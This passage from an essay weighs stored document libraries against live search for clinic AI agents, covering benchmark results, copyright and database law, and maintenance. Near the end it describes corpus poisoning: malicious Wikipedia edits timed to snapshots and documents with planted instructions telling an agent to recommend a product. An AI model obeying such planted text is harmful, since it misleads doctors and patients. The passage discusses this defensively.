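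Some questions require finding every relevant passage, such as listing all the drugs in a handbook that need a lower dose in kidney disease. A search that stops at the ten best passages will miss some. *MExAS* (2026) includes a brute-force alternative that has an inexpensive model, GPT-6-Luna, read the entire corpus in batches. At the listed price of $0.10 per million tokens, each question costs about 20 cents for a 2-million-token handbook and would cost about $680 for all of Wikipedia.

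The choice of model can matter more than the corpus. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested three models with and without access to their corpus of 553 million documents. The table shows two of their four question sets: HotpotQA, which combines facts from Wikipedia articles, and questions adapted from BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | HotpotQA, no library | HotpotQA, with library | BrowseComp-Plus, no library | BrowseComp-Plus, with library |
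|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (hosted) | 89.7% | 94.6% | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 36.8% | 65.7% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight) | 27.5% | 70.1% | 5.0% | 16.3% |

On HotpotQA, the two small models, which a clinic could run on a workstation, improved a lot with the library but still did worse than the hosted model did from its weights alone. Some of the hosted model's lead may come from having seen the questions in training, and an answer from the weights has no source a doctor can check. Still, if a clinic gives up a strong hosted model to keep everything in-house, a good library probably won't make up the difference.

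When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the right documents, it correctly answered 32 of the 34 questions it had missed while searching. Most of a strong model's remaining errors therefore come from failing to find the evidence or from how the search tool presents it.

### What the builder may copy

Public-domain works are the simplest case. In the United States these include anything published before 1931, but a medical handbook from 1930 is dangerous to follow. Texts that US federal employees write as part of their jobs are more useful, since they have no copyright in the United States and include much current health advice.

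Wikipedia's text is under the Creative Commons license CC BY-SA 4.0. The license's conditions apply when someone shares the text with the public, so a clinic that indexes Wikipedia for its own staff does not have to add credits. If the clinic opens the agent to the public and the answers quote articles, it has to credit the authors, link to the license and mention any changes. A link to the article is normally enough as credit, and software can add it automatically because the index already stores a link with each passage. Anyone who shares an adapted version must put it under the same license or a compatible one. Wikipedia's pictures have separate licenses, which is another reason to take only the text.

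The subscription contract determines how an agent may use a subscription database. Many subscriptions let staff read and download individual articles but forbid systematic downloading or use with AI tools. The clinic should ask whether an agent may search on behalf of all its doctors or only named users. In the EU, such terms cannot override the text and data mining exception for scientific research, but an ordinary clinic does not qualify for it.

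Buying a book does not settle whether an agent may use a copy of it. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup allowed a company to scan printed books it had bought and keep one digital copy in place of each. The clinic could cite this ruling if it had scanned a printed handbook it owned, though its case would differ because its agent would also show passages to readers. But the clinic's copy is digital, so the purchase terms matter, and the law also restricts breaking an e-book's copy protection. In Europe, the exception for private copying covers individuals acting for non-commercial purposes, so it may help a doctor at home but not the clinic.

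Web pages are under copyright even when they are free to read. The European mining exception may not help, because a library that shows passages to readers is hard to describe as analysis. Existing web collections don't solve the problem. Users of ClueWeb22 must sign an agreement that limits them to research, so a clinic could not use it for daily work. FineWeb has no such agreement, but a collection's license does not necessarily cover the rights of the people who wrote the pages.

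The EU's separate database right matters most for tables. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the database starts a new term. Suppose a European publisher sells an electronic table of 2,000 doses. A lawful user may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, whatever the contract says, so looking up one dose is allowed. Indexing the whole table copies all of it and needs permission, even though each dose is a fact. The exception for private purposes doesn't apply, because it covers only non-electronic databases.

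### Keeping a library private and sharing it

The reproduction right applies to a company's internal copies even if nobody else sees them, and those copies are not private in the way that a person's notes are. Keeping copies internal does avoid the distribution and making-available rights, and it gives copyright owners less reason to sue. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a US appeals court held that it was not fair use for an oil company's scientist to photocopy journal articles to keep on file, partly because Texaco could have bought a license for the copies. A clinic that stores journal articles for its agent is in a similar position, although the agent may use them differently.

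Sharing the library with another clinic involves those other rights, and most licenses for internal use would forbid it. Sharing only the vectors is still risky, because software can sometimes recover the original wording from them.

Researchers commonly share what others need to rebuild their data instead of the data itself. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), a comparison of commercial search services, comes with the code and settings for the experiments but not the search results or page text, because of the services' policies and other people's rights. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish their questions and the identifiers of the relevant documents, and users get the documents from the original collection. Two clinics could do the same by exchanging a list of sources, dates and hashes. Each would then buy or download its own copies and use the hashes to check whether they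 match.

### Objections and replies

A stored library goes out of date. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) argues that live search picks up newly published data and avoids "the staleness of static corpora". Ning and colleagues also list weak coverage of recent events as a limitation of their system. With monthly updates, a document is on average about two weeks behind, which is fine for anatomy but not for an urgent drug recall. The clinic can update safety notices daily and the encyclopedia twice a year, and have the agent state the date of each source. It can also allow live search for questions about recent events, if it accepts the loss of privacy.

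Gaps in a local corpus are harder to notice than outdated documents. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues searched for support for the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions in 553 million documents, a library 5,500 times the size of the original one. They kept only 80 questions and had to change more than half of those. However, they required support for every detail of a question, and their keyword search may have missed some evidence. In the *OpenResearcher* experiment, the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 44% when the researchers left out about 10,000 documents they had gathered for their questions, although 15 million others remained. A model trained on the agent's searches without those documents scored 6% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 55% when the documents were included.

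A clinic has an easier task, because its doctors ask about a limited field and it can choose sources to match. It should log the questions for which the agent finds nothing and use the log to decide which sources to acquire next.

A local library needs people to maintain it, because licenses expire, publishers change file formats, and somebody has to decide whether a new guideline replaces an old one or adds to it. Chen and colleagues needed 14 students and more than 400 hours to verify the evidence for their benchmark, or roughly half an hour for each question they kept. A clinic doesn't need to check its sources that closely, but a neglected library may be worse than none because doctors will trust it. A small practice would probably do better to subscribe to a service that maintains licensed sources and keep only its own documents locally.

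Errors last longer in a stored library than on the live web. Volunteers often remove a malicious edit to Wikipedia within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then preserves it. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia's snapshots would capture an article and time an edit to match. A document can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, for example to recommend a certain product. An agent that might find such a page once on the live web could retrieve it from a library for every similar question. But a library lets the clinic scan every document before adding it, compare each new snapshot with the last one, and permanently delete bad pages.

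The research corpus in *HybridResearcher* deliberately includes fabricated documents that support the answers to training questions. This is reasonable for training an agent, but nobody should reuse such a corpus as a medical reference.

Publishers may lose income when an agent reads a stored copy. A site funded by advertising earns nothing when the agent answers later questions from that copy. Live search is little better for such a site, because software does not look at advertisements, but the publisher can at least see the visits and charge for them. This objection is therefore strongest against libraries of scraped pages, especially pages from news sites and small specialist sites that have nothing else to sell.

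It is weaker for a handbook whose publisher sells licenses. A license may be worth more than a copy on a shelf if an agent consults the book all day, and the clinic can use its logs to count how often the agent consulted each chapter. The publisher could set a price by the number of doctors or lookups, but charging by the lookup would make the clinic pay more whenever its agent double-checked a dose.
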